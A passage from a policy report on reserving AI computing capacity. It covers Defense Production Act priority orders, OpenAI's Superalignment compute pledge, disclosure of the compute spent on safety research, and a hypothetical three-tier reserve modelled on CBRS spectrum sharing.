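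He asked Congress and the administration to work together on the best way to address the shortage, and said the solution had to go beyond one-time funding. He didn't specify a budget, a number of chips or a bill, or say who should build or operate the computers.

His main argument was that an agency that orders machines only when it needs them will always be behind, because models improve within months and new computing takes much longer to install. His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had it, researchers there could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security work as soon as the model became available. The example shows the value of having suitable hardware on site, but not how much hardware the government needs.

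OpenAI would benefit from the policy. It sells models to the government, and Lehane used the letter to promote two of its cybersecurity programs. Agencies with more computers that can run frontier models could buy more from OpenAI and would have less reason to demand priority on its servers. The point about timing would hold whichever company's models the agencies used, so OpenAI's interest doesn't undermine it.

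Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, while conceding differences. The most important is that unused computing time can't be stored the way oil can. If 10,000 accelerators sit idle for a year, 87.6 million accelerator-hours are lost, and the chips are a year closer to obsolescence. The government also releases reserve oil to refiners, which eases a shortage for everyone, whereas Lehane wanted computing for the government's own missions. The air fleet is a better comparison for reserved computing because its planes carry paying passengers until the military needs them.

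Dedicated government computers would not interrupt anyone's running job. The agencies would decide how to use them, and taxpayers would pay for them. In a shortage, however, the government's purchases would make other customers wait for chips.

Lehane's letter cited a New York Times report from four days earlier that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that President Trump signed a memorandum in June that called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. The dates alone don't show that the letter influenced the memorandum.

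### Argonne's privately financed center

On July 21, 2026, Argonne National Laboratory asked companies and universities for ideas on a center with computing at the scale of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the chip designer NVIDIA has agreed to be an anchor partner. Argonne expects private investors to finance much of the infrastructure, with at least $6 billion needed in the first 18 months.

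The center would be part of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for using AI in science. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that officials announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the program at a July summit. Microsoft offered researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. This contribution was voluntary, like those to the COVID-19 consortium, and equals less than 1 percent of what Argonne's first phase needs.

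The investors in Argonne's center will want their money back, so the division of its capacity matters more than the number of chips. A request for information commits nobody, so the laboratory could still choose among several arrangements. Running 100,000 GPUs for a year provides 876 million GPU-hours. Recovering $6 billion over five years would take about $1.37 per GPU-hour, before interest, electricity and staff. If scientists used half of the hours for free and the investors sold the rest, the price would have to be $2.74. With a quarter reserved for science, it would be $1.83. These are minimums, because the $6 billion covers only the first phase.

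A fixed split would displace nobody, but one side's machines could sit idle while the other side had a queue. Letting each side borrow the other's idle machines would keep more of the center in use, but the contract would need to specify who yields, how quickly, and who pays for lost work. Commercial tenants who help finance a building may be less willing to accept interruption than scientists who use a public machine like Polaris for free.

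### How a rated order moves ahead

If no company will agree to terms, the government can turn to Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president promote the national defense by requiring companies to fill federal orders before those of other customers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a University of Minnesota law professor, describes this as routine in military purchasing, including for software and IT services.

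Orders under this system carry one of two ratings. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), the department's instructions to its own staff, reserves DX for programs of the highest national priority and gives DO to all other authorized programs. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. The supplier has to comply even if that means failing customers who ordered earlier.

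Suppose a cloud company has leased all of its 10,000 accelerators to commercial customers, and an agency places a DO order for 3,000. The company has to fill the order, which leaves its commercial customers with 7,000. If a DX order for 8,000 then arrives, the DO order gets only the remaining 2,000 and the commercial customers get nothing. DX, DO and unrated orders form three priority levels, as in CBRS, but priority belongs to a contract and not to a class of users. One agency can have all three kinds of order with the same supplier.

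Before officials can issue a rating, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security, or a delegate, must find that the program is necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The definition of national defense is broad and includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. Energy Department staff must check, where practicable, whether a rating would conflict with other federal programs. For industrial purchases, their instructions don't call for a similar check for conflicts with the supplier's private customers.

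The government pays for what it orders. A supplier can normally refuse an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the supplier doesn't offer the item or service, but the Commerce Department can override either ground. But a customer who loses capacity to an order generally can't recover the loss from the cloud company, because Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects suppliers from damages for acts that result from complying. For a large training job, months of delay might do far more harm than losing the work since the last checkpoint.

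The government can also place rated orders for chips. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a research center at Vanderbilt University, proposed using the Act to obtain GPUs for a public cloud if Congress did not appropriate the money. Such an order would put the government ahead of other buyers in the manufacturer's queue. Those buyers would get their machines later, but none of their running jobs would stop. For a need that officials can foresee a year ahead, this is much less disruptive than taking accelerators that customers are already using.

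Title I also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities, which could mean rationing computing across the whole market. The Energy Department calls any request for an allocation "extraordinary" and requires senior leaders to be involved. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that the government had barely used the power since the Korean War. The Trump administration extended the Energy Department's authority over allocation for energy needs in March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*.

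### An Act that may lapse on December 11

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress extended them from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and then to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the later extension on September 1 (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, 2026), and it became law the next day (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). In October, Trump invoked the Act in an order on energy (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

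The Act last lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. It thought they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. A government that relied on the Act for emergency computing would therefore be safer signing a rated contract beforehand, since an agency without one might be unable to place rated orders if a crisis came during a lapse.

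A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act powers until September 2031 but narrow them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could use Title I priorities only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The new condition would rule out a priority rating for routine AI work, but it would be less of an obstacle to a determined president, who can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first.

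### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the administration threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic. The company's contract with the Defense Department prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. The AP reported that officials had warned Anthropic they could cancel the contract, label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Act to get more control over its products. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act by Friday and chosen the supply chain risk label and a government-wide ban.

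The dispute was about the terms of use, not about who got capacity first. Rozenshtein considered the government's right to be served before Anthropic's other customers well established. Removing the restrictions was harder to classify. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service, so a version without them was a product it had never sold. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government on this question. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been much more like ordering a new product.

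An order for accelerators that a cloud company already rents out avoids this problem, because the company would be selling its usual service to a different customer. The government's claim is therefore stronger for capacity than for the rules that come with a model. The problem would return if an agency asked for something the company doesn't offer, such as machines in a secure building with only government staff.

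The government may not need to issue an order. Baker observed that the availability of such a power can be enough to get a result through consultation. A cloud company that receives a request for 5,000 accelerators knows that a rated order could follow. It may agree and displace its own customers, and outsiders would then have no order to count or challenge.

### Permission to transmit and ownership of a computer

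Every private station in CBRS needs FCC authority to transmit, so the agency could make giving way to the Navy a condition of using the band. The government has no general way to attach such a condition to private computing, because companies need no comparable federal license to run jobs on their own accelerators. It has to rely on what the owner has agreed to or what the law requires.

| Arrangement | Basis of the government's claim | Can the private party refuse? |
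|---|---|---|
| CBRS, for comparison | The FCC's control over permission to transmit | No, except by not using the band |
| COVID-19 consortium | Members' consent | Yes, since no formal agreement bound the members |
| Proposed computing reserve | Agreements signed before a crisis | Before signing; afterward, only as the agreement allows |
| OpenAI's strategic compute | Government control of dedicated machines | Vendors may decline to sell, unless the order is rated |
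| Argonne's proposed center | A contract with investors for a center on the laboratory's land | Before signing |
| Rated order | The Defense Production Act | Only on limited grounds |

The Act lets an agency get priority access to a company's accelerators, but not take ownership of its data center. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

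Cloud contracts already do part of what the FCC's rules do. If the government bought first claim on a provider's spot machines, the customers it displaced would already have accepted that risk in return for a discount, and the government would not need an emergency law.

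## Computing set aside for safety research

An AI developer can reserve accelerators for safety research without an emergency law because it already controls them, but it can also reassign them the next quarter. OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve capacity this way in July 2023, and ten months later it disbanded the team that was meant to use the computing.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which had four years to solve the problem.

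The commitment was for a fifth of the computing OpenAI had "secured" by mid-2023, which soon became a small share of its total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips (a widely used Nvidia accelerator) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,600 chips, or about 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 1.2 percent in 2025. This calculation is rough, because "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

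The schedule was even less clear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Running 20,600 chips nonstop for four years takes about 722 million chip-hours. OpenAI's 2025 fleet could supply that in 18 days, so the company could wait until shortly before July 2027 to deliver all of it and still meet the literal wording.

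The company also promised the computing for work on a problem, not to a particular team. In its announcement, it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. So refusing one team's request didn't by itself break the promise.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent. It received a much smaller share of the regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Teams could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If so, ordinary competition for chips caused it more than the conflict over Altman did,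 and safety teams elsewhere could expect the same treatment.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. According to a summary by Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation two years later put the team's share of computing at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and the two investigations may have relied on some of the same people, but Leike complained under his own name and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict him.

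In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company, but did not say how much computing it had actually used for them. According to NDTV, Altman repeated on X that the company would give at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

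The 2024 wording differed from the 2023 promise because OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products like ChatGPT could now count toward the 20 percent. The 2023 announcement had described the new team's work as an addition to that existing work. An outsider could not check either version without knowing how much computing OpenAI had in July 2023, how much its safety projects had used, and which projects it counted.

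### What developers publish now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable figure.

The 6 percent leaves out the computing that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and customers, so the 20,600 chips would have been about 2.4 percent of its research computing that year. Even if OpenAI had fully honored its pledge, safety would have received a smaller share than Anthropic reported.

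A share measured over one week also depends on what else is running. Suppose safety projects use 6 of every 100 research accelerators, and a training run that occupies 40 of them ends. If those 40 then go to customers, the safety share rises to 10 percent even though safety projects still use only 6. Anthropic also cautioned, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that the share doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model.

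Anthropic did not promise to keep the share at 6 percent, and nobody outside the company has audited the number. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, who would monitor measurements like this one and have access to internal data comparable to what Anthropic's own risk staff have. If that happens, it would be a much better check than the senators had in 2024.

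More recently, in August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At that rate, about one accelerator-hour in six goes to monitoring on the work it covers. This is a large safety expense, but it pays for monitoring existing systems, not for research.

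| Figure | Share of what | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Computing secured by July 2023, spread over four years | Controlling superintelligent AI; from 2024, safety work across the company |
| Superalignment's reported share: 1–2% | OpenAI's computing | One team's work |
| Anthropic's estimate: 6% | Research and development computing in one week of July 2026 | Whatever Anthropic classifies as safety work |
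| OpenAI's monitoring: about 20% extra | Apparently the work that OpenAI monitors | Monitoring, with no research |

### Public and charitable computing

Researchers outside these companies mostly depend on public or donated machines. In the United States, the largest effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 to give academics computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies. A new operations center, created in September 2026, is meant to turn the pilot into a lasting program. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, and the plan depends on funding from the legislature.

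The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has an Alignment Project that funds independent research on keeping AI systems under control. The project offers some grantees cloud computing as well as cash. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a computing cluster that safety researchers can use for free.

| Program | Is safety a named purpose? | How it chooses users | What a user gets |
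|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Yes, among several | Reviewers assess each proposal | A fixed allocation for a limited time |
| CalCompute | Yes, along with ethics, equity and sustainability | Undecided; the consortium must recommend a process | Undecided |
| Alignment Project | Yes, the main one | Expert reviewers assess proposals in listed research areas | A grant, which can include cloud credits |
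| Center for AI Safety cluster | Yes, the only one | Researchers apply to the center | Free time on the cluster |

None of the three running programs gives safety researchers a right to displace another user's computing job. Researchers apply for time, and successful applicants get a quota. This protects them from the problem Superalignment had, because the programs' managers have no product launches competing for the same machines, but it doesn't help a researcher who suddenly needs ten times as much computing for a week.

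The amounts are also small. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page lists 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which provide about 700,000 chip-hours a year. OpenAI's 2025 fleet could do that much work in 25 minutes, even if an A100 were as fast as the newer H100.

### Deciding what counts as safety

A safety reserve needs someone to decide which projects belong in it, and many projects serve both safety and a company's other goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, was one of the methods that OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed for aligning AI. It also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing to study alignment. A company could use a similar system to build more powerful models.

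The most detailed attempts to separate safety research from other computing come from people who want to slow AI development by limiting the computing that goes to "capabilities", meaning work that makes models more powerful. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count a workload as capabilities if it improves them at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count a harmless project as capabilities than let a company avoid the limit by renaming its work. They ignore projects that use little computing, because misclassifying one hardly affects the total.

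This caution makes sense for a limit on capabilities work, but it would cause problems in a reserve. A safety project misclassified as capabilities work would compete with other research for a smaller pool of machines under a limit, but in a reserve it would lose access to the machines set aside for safety research. Superalignment might have failed the strict test, since a method for supervising smarter models could also help train them. A looser test would admit that work, but it would also admit any product team that could describe its next training run as a reliability study.

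Existing programs avoid much of this difficulty by judging a project before it starts. The Alignment Project invites proposals on particular research problems, and its reviewers can reject any that look like product development. NAIRR's reviewers seldom need to decide whether a project is safety research, because safety is only one of the subjects they fund. The judgment is least independent when a developer decides which of its own projects are safety work, as Anthropic does.

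Dean and Larsen propose that developers log every workload with its owner, chip type, hours, code and data, then classify it using AI and human reviewers. Developers would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and misreporting would ideally carry legal liability.

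The sample of 30 would catch large-scale relabeling fairly well. If a tenth of the computing labeled non-capabilities were capabilities work, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If 2 percent were mislabeled, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Both figures assume that a reader can recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which is doubtful because the company writes the description.

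Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capabilities work. But if the error is 6 percent of all computing, it could exceed the computing a company uses for safety research.

### What a reserve would gain and waste

Safety research is vulnerable when chips are scarce. A manager can see within weeks what more accelerators do for a product, while an alignment experiment may take a year to show that an idea doesn't work, and this comparison comes up again with each quarterly budget. OpenAI's record is the best evidence that safety research loses computing to products, though it concerns one team at one company. OpenAI's leaders may also have preferred a different kind of safety work. After Leike left, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach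 that put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

A fixed share would remove the decision from those reviews. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, the developer loses little by committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. This exception matters because much real safety work does.

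Gan also compared taking computing from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. When customers' computing went to safety research early in the period, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 51 percent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much danger an extra accelerator-hour of safety research removes, so the results are more useful for comparing sources of computing than for predicting the benefit of a reserve.

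The most obvious drawback of reserving computing is that machines may sit idle. If Anthropic reserved 20 percent of its research computing for safety and safety projects kept using 6 percent, 70 percent of the reserved machines would be idle unless others could borrow them. Borrowers' jobs would then have to be checkpointed and restarted when safety projects reclaimed the machines. Superalignment, by contrast, asked for more machines than it got. A reserve that adjusted to actual requests would have left few machines idle there, though researchers with a guaranteed share might request more than they need.

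Safety teams may run out of researchers before they run out of chips. The 20,600 chips in OpenAI's pledge would have given each of Superalignment's 25 members more than 800, running day and night. At 1 to 2 percent of the same stock, each would have had between 41 and 82. Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so computing was probably the limit at 1 to 2 percent. At 20 percent, the team would probably have needed many more researchers to use all the chips. Outside researchers also need access to the most advanced models, which a public cluster can't provide unless the developers cooperate.

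IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes shifting resources only when the danger justifies it. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing from that research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Protection in a Dynamic Protection Area (DPA) is also conditional, but it depends on a radar that sensors can detect from outside. Most evidence that a company had crossed a threshold would be in its own records.

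## Whether a three-tier scheme could govern reserved computing

No published proposal appears to apply CBRS's rules to computing. The nearest idea borrows from spectrum auctions. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) reports that Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel prize for his work on auction design, is helping to build an exchange for chip time. Customers could bid for an unbroken stretch of machine time, or accept a break if someone else needed the machines urgently. The exchange would put a price on interruption, but no class of user would always come first.

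A three-tier scheme is therefore hypothetical, and its parts have to come from the cases. For example, a data center with 100,000 accelerators might reserve 20,000 of them. Government agencies dealing with an emergency would rank first, followed by safety researchers, who would have a fixed quota. Anyone else could run jobs on idle reserved machines if they agreed to give them up on demand. The other 80,000 accelerators would be outside the scheme.

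### Where each part would come from

| Part of the scheme | Closest model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the top tier | SPRUCE's right-of-way tokens | Yes |
| What triggers a claim | CBRS's coastal sensors | Only for disasters that another agency announces |
| How fast others must yield | The 300-second limit in CBRS | Partly, because saving a job can take longer |
| What happens when the signal fails | A DPA that activates by default | No |
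| Who may use the idle reserve | Use-or-share | Yes, though the choice of borrowers matters more |
| Who coordinates | The SASs | Not inside one data center |
| Who pays | Discounts for interruptible jobs | Yes |

The Navy holds the top tier in CBRS because its radars were in the band before the commercial users. In a data center the owner was there first, and an agency in the top tier would be a newcomer, so someone would have to decide who qualifies for it. SPRUCE's urgent-computing tokens are a good model for this because each one covered only certain people and machines.

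Safety researchers fit the middle tier better than the top one because a team like Superalignment needs machines every week, whereas a flood forecast needs them for only a few hours. A Priority Access License (PAL) is a reasonable model because it gives its holder a fixed amount of capacity with lower priority than the incumbent's. The auction used to assign PALs would not suit computing, since product teams would outbid researchers. Reviewers would have to assign the quotas, as they do for NAIRR.

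The closest equivalent to a radar sensor in computing was the LEAD weather project's software, which activated SPRUCE tokens in response to official storm warnings. The researchers who wanted the computers didn't issue those warnings, so they couldn't exaggerate them. The same method could work for earthquakes or declared disasters, but it would not work for a cyberattack the government is keeping secret or for a safety experiment.

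CBRS's 300-second limit would be too short for a job that needs half an hour to save its progress. The length of notice could instead depend on urgency, as it did with SPRUCE's colored labels. An agency that knows a week ahead that it will need machines should have to book them.

CBRS's move list carries over well to reserved computing if jobs are ranked by how much work would be lost by stopping them, instead of by interference. Suppose two jobs each occupy 4,000 accelerators. One saved its progress 5 minutes ago, so stopping it would lose 333 accelerator-hours of work. The other saved 55 minutes ago, so stopping it would lose 3,667. A scheduler could keep this ranking up to date so that the list was ready before any claim arrived.

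The fail-safe default is the part of the scheme least suited to reserved computing. A DPA activates when its sensors fail because a radar crew may need the channel and has no reason to ask for it. An agency that can't reach a claims server knows what it needs and can telephone the data center. Borrowers' jobs should therefore keep running when the server fails, as long as staff there are answering calls.

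Some evidence from radio suggests that sharing works better than a fixed split for idle capacity. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026) compared the two in a simulation with 2,000 scenarios. Fixed licensing and a selective form of sharing both gave the incumbent full protection, but operators' access was 50 percent under licensing and 89 percent under selective sharing. A looser form of sharing raised access to 99.5 percent but slightly reduced the incumbent's protection, to 99.91 percent. In computing, the top tier can have full protection without this trade-off, because a stopped job does not interfere with anyone.

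That difference also makes a coordinator less necessary. Base stations from different companies interfere with one another, so the SASs have to exchange records and run the same algorithm. A job in one data center doesn't slow down a job in another, and each owner already controls its own machines through a scheduler. A coordinator would be useful if the reserve were spread across several owners, but it would work more like the COVID-19 consortium, which matched projects to machines, than like an SAS. It usually couldn't combine 2,000 free accelerators from each of ten companies to run a job that needs 20,000 working in step.

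An AI company that sets up a reserve must decide whether to take the machines from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options by the services that customers lose. In the model's baseline, with a modest limit on those losses, customers lose less when the machines come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64 percent of the company's computing. According to Anthropic's financial statements, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be under 64 percent.

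### What lending out the reserve saves

Suppose agencies claim the whole reserve on 36 days a year, and each day is a separate claim. If the machines are idle on the other 329 days, the waste is:

20,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 329 days ≈ 158 million accelerator-hours

That is 90 percent of what the reserve could supply in a year. If the data center lends the machines out and each claim costs the borrowers 25 minutes, as in the earlier training example, the loss is:

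20,000 accelerators × 25 minutes ÷ 60 × 36 claims = 300,000 accelerator-hours

Lending reserved computers would be worse than leaving them idle only if borrowers lost more than nine days of work with each claim. Claims come nine days apart on average, so this could happen only if borrowers never saved their work.

The result depends on some of the assumptions much more than on others:

| Assumption | Accelerator-hours lost in a year |
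|---|---|
| The reserve is idle between claims | 158 million |
| The data center lends all of it, and each claim costs 25 minutes | 0.3 million |
| Borrowers save every two hours, so each claim costs 70 minutes | 0.84 million |
| A quarter of the reserve can't be shared | 39.7 million |
| One borrower's job spans the reserve and 30,000 other accelerators, which then sit idle during each claim | 26.7 million |

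The data center could avoid the last case by keeping borrowers' jobs inside the reserve or by admitting only software that can continue on fewer machines.

An hour on a machine that may be taken back is also worth less than a guaranteed hour. If borrowed hours are valued at the largest discount on spot machines, 158 million of them would be worth about as much as 14 million guaranteed hours, still 47 times the loss from interruptions.

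Accelerator-hours don't measure missed deadlines, though. If 36 days of claims were spread over the year, a borrower whose training run needs the whole reserve for 14 days would finish a day or two late, but if they came in one stretch, the run could finish five weeks late. The single long claim would still score better in the calculation, because it interrupts the run only once.

Live services cope with interruption even worse than training jobs do, so training jobs are the best borrowers. But an AI company that lent idle machines reserved for safety research to its own training runs would be using most of the reserve to make its models more powerful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development, would require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers. Requiring borrowers to serve outside customers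 would similarly keep the idle machines out of capability research, but it would give them to live services, which cope worst with interruption.

Agencies may also claim machines at the same time. If two agencies each need 15,000 accelerators on the same day, the reserve is 10,000 short, even though it has been free for most of the year. A heat wave or storm that led an agency to claim machines might also limit the electricity available to run them. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a US order in October authorized an electricity distributor to direct large customers to backup power.

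Classified work is the hardest to fit into a three-tier scheme. Security rules may forbid a classified job from using machines that other customers' jobs have just left, or may require a separate building. If this affects a quarter of the reserve, as assumed in the table, those 5,000 accelerators would waste about 130 times as much computing as all the interruptions in the basic lending case.

### Checking a claim without a sensor

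The main objection to the scheme is that sensors can detect a radar's transmissions but cannot verify an agency's claim that it needs computing.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists features that make AI chips a practical target for regulation, including that owners can physically deny access to them and that their output is easy to quantify and verify. An auditor could therefore confirm that an agency held 20,000 accelerators for a day and kept them busy, but could not tell from this whether the work could have waited until the following week.

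The military's portal bookings in CBRS have the same weakness, so commercial users complain about over-reservation. ITIF's *Building on Uncle Sam's "Beachfront" Spectrum* (2023) argues that policymakers can no longer take federal agencies at their word about how much spectrum they need, because mentioning national security or safety tends to end the discussion. Agencies would also cite national security and safety to reserve computers.

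An annual budget of priority hours would discourage agencies from exaggerating their needs without requiring anyone to judge those needs. Thirty-six days of the whole reserve come to 17.3 million accelerator-hours. An agency that took 20,000 accelerators when it needed 5,000 would use up its budget four times as fast. Officials tend to use up whatever remains of a budget at the end of the year, but letting agencies carry unused hours forward would help. A long crisis could still exhaust an honest agency's budget, and someone would then have to judge its need before granting more hours.

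Charging for claims would have a similar effect, but the price should cover every hour that an agency holds the machines, whether or not it uses them. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the work lost in one claim on the whole reserve would cost $25,000, which would deter nobody, while a day's use of the machines would cost $1.44 million. Even the higher charge would hardly matter to a well-funded defense agency, and most university safety researchers couldn't pay it. An exchange like the one Salmon describes would help with compensation, because the borrowers' bids would show how much interruption costs them.

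Public logs would let outsiders spot patterns across claims. A log could list the agency, the number of machines, the notice given, and how busy the machines were, perhaps 90 days late and with only totals for classified work. For safety research, disclosure could replace much of the checking. AI Futures Project would have companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the computing they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety work.

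Researchers might then keep the company's best code out of their experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the results less relevant to its strongest models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and suggests starting with an allocation of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it. The government could raise the allocation to about 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

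Outside reviewers couldn't approve an urgent flood forecast in advance, but with 36 claims a year, they could examine every one afterward and deduct hours from any agency that had exaggerated. Some claims would require reviewers with security clearances, who are probably close to the agencies they would be judging.

A company's safety claims would be harder to review because the records are poor. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6 percent estimate for safety work relied on best-effort labels. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent auditors. The accord doesn't specify how much computing should go to safety research, so the auditors have no target to check the companies against.

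Expiration dates limit how long a bad claim lasts. A claim could end automatically after a day, like a SPRUCE session, and an agency's right to make claims could expire each year unless someone renewed it. Renewal can become routine, as it has with the FCC's storm waivers. In the paper that proposed selling the Navy's rank, Joe Kane of ITIF also warned that a federal user with little activity in a band might accept priority there to avoid losing the band altogether. An agency that got its reserve for free would have the same reason to keep it, so renewal should depend on the agency's record in the log.

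Budgets combined with review after the fact look like the strongest substitute for a sensor, because a budget restrains honest overestimates and a review can punish agencies that exaggerate deliberately. They would still be worse than a sensor, since every substitute burdens agencies whose need is real, while the Navy gets its channel without paperwork whenever its radar is on.

### Who could abuse the top tier

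A government that could claim computers might use that power against a company it disliked. In CBRS, the Navy cannot single out a company this way, because an algorithm picks the stations that must leave a channel. A computing scheme should also leave the choice to software. The agency would state how many accelerators it needed and for how long, and the scheduler would use a published rule to choose which jobs to stop.

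The administration's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic shows that this concern is realistic. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal order under the Act would comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do that within days, but a data center can clear its machines within minutes, so a judge would often rule after the job had stopped. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from limits that apply before the claim.

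AI Futures Project says of its own proposals that if every company has to set aside the same share of its computing, officials can't use the rule to punish one of them. It considers a system that relies on officials' or assessors' judgment of each company's risk easier to abuse. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing could concentrate power, and they recommend procedural safeguards. One mechanism they discuss would require several parties to consent to a risky training run. The same requirement could apply to very large claims, with an official outside the claiming agency as one of the parties. Reaching that official would delay the response.

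A dominant coordinator could do subtler damage if it were a cloud company that controlled the list of jobs to stop, because it could protect its own jobs and displace its competitors'. In CBRS, Federated's rivals could notice such favoritism because they hold the same station records, but cloud companies would be less willing to share their customers' job sizes and save times. The cryptographic proof that Purbasha and colleagues designed for CBRS would let displaced customers check the ranking without the companies sharing that data, but it wouldn't let them check whether the data was accurate.

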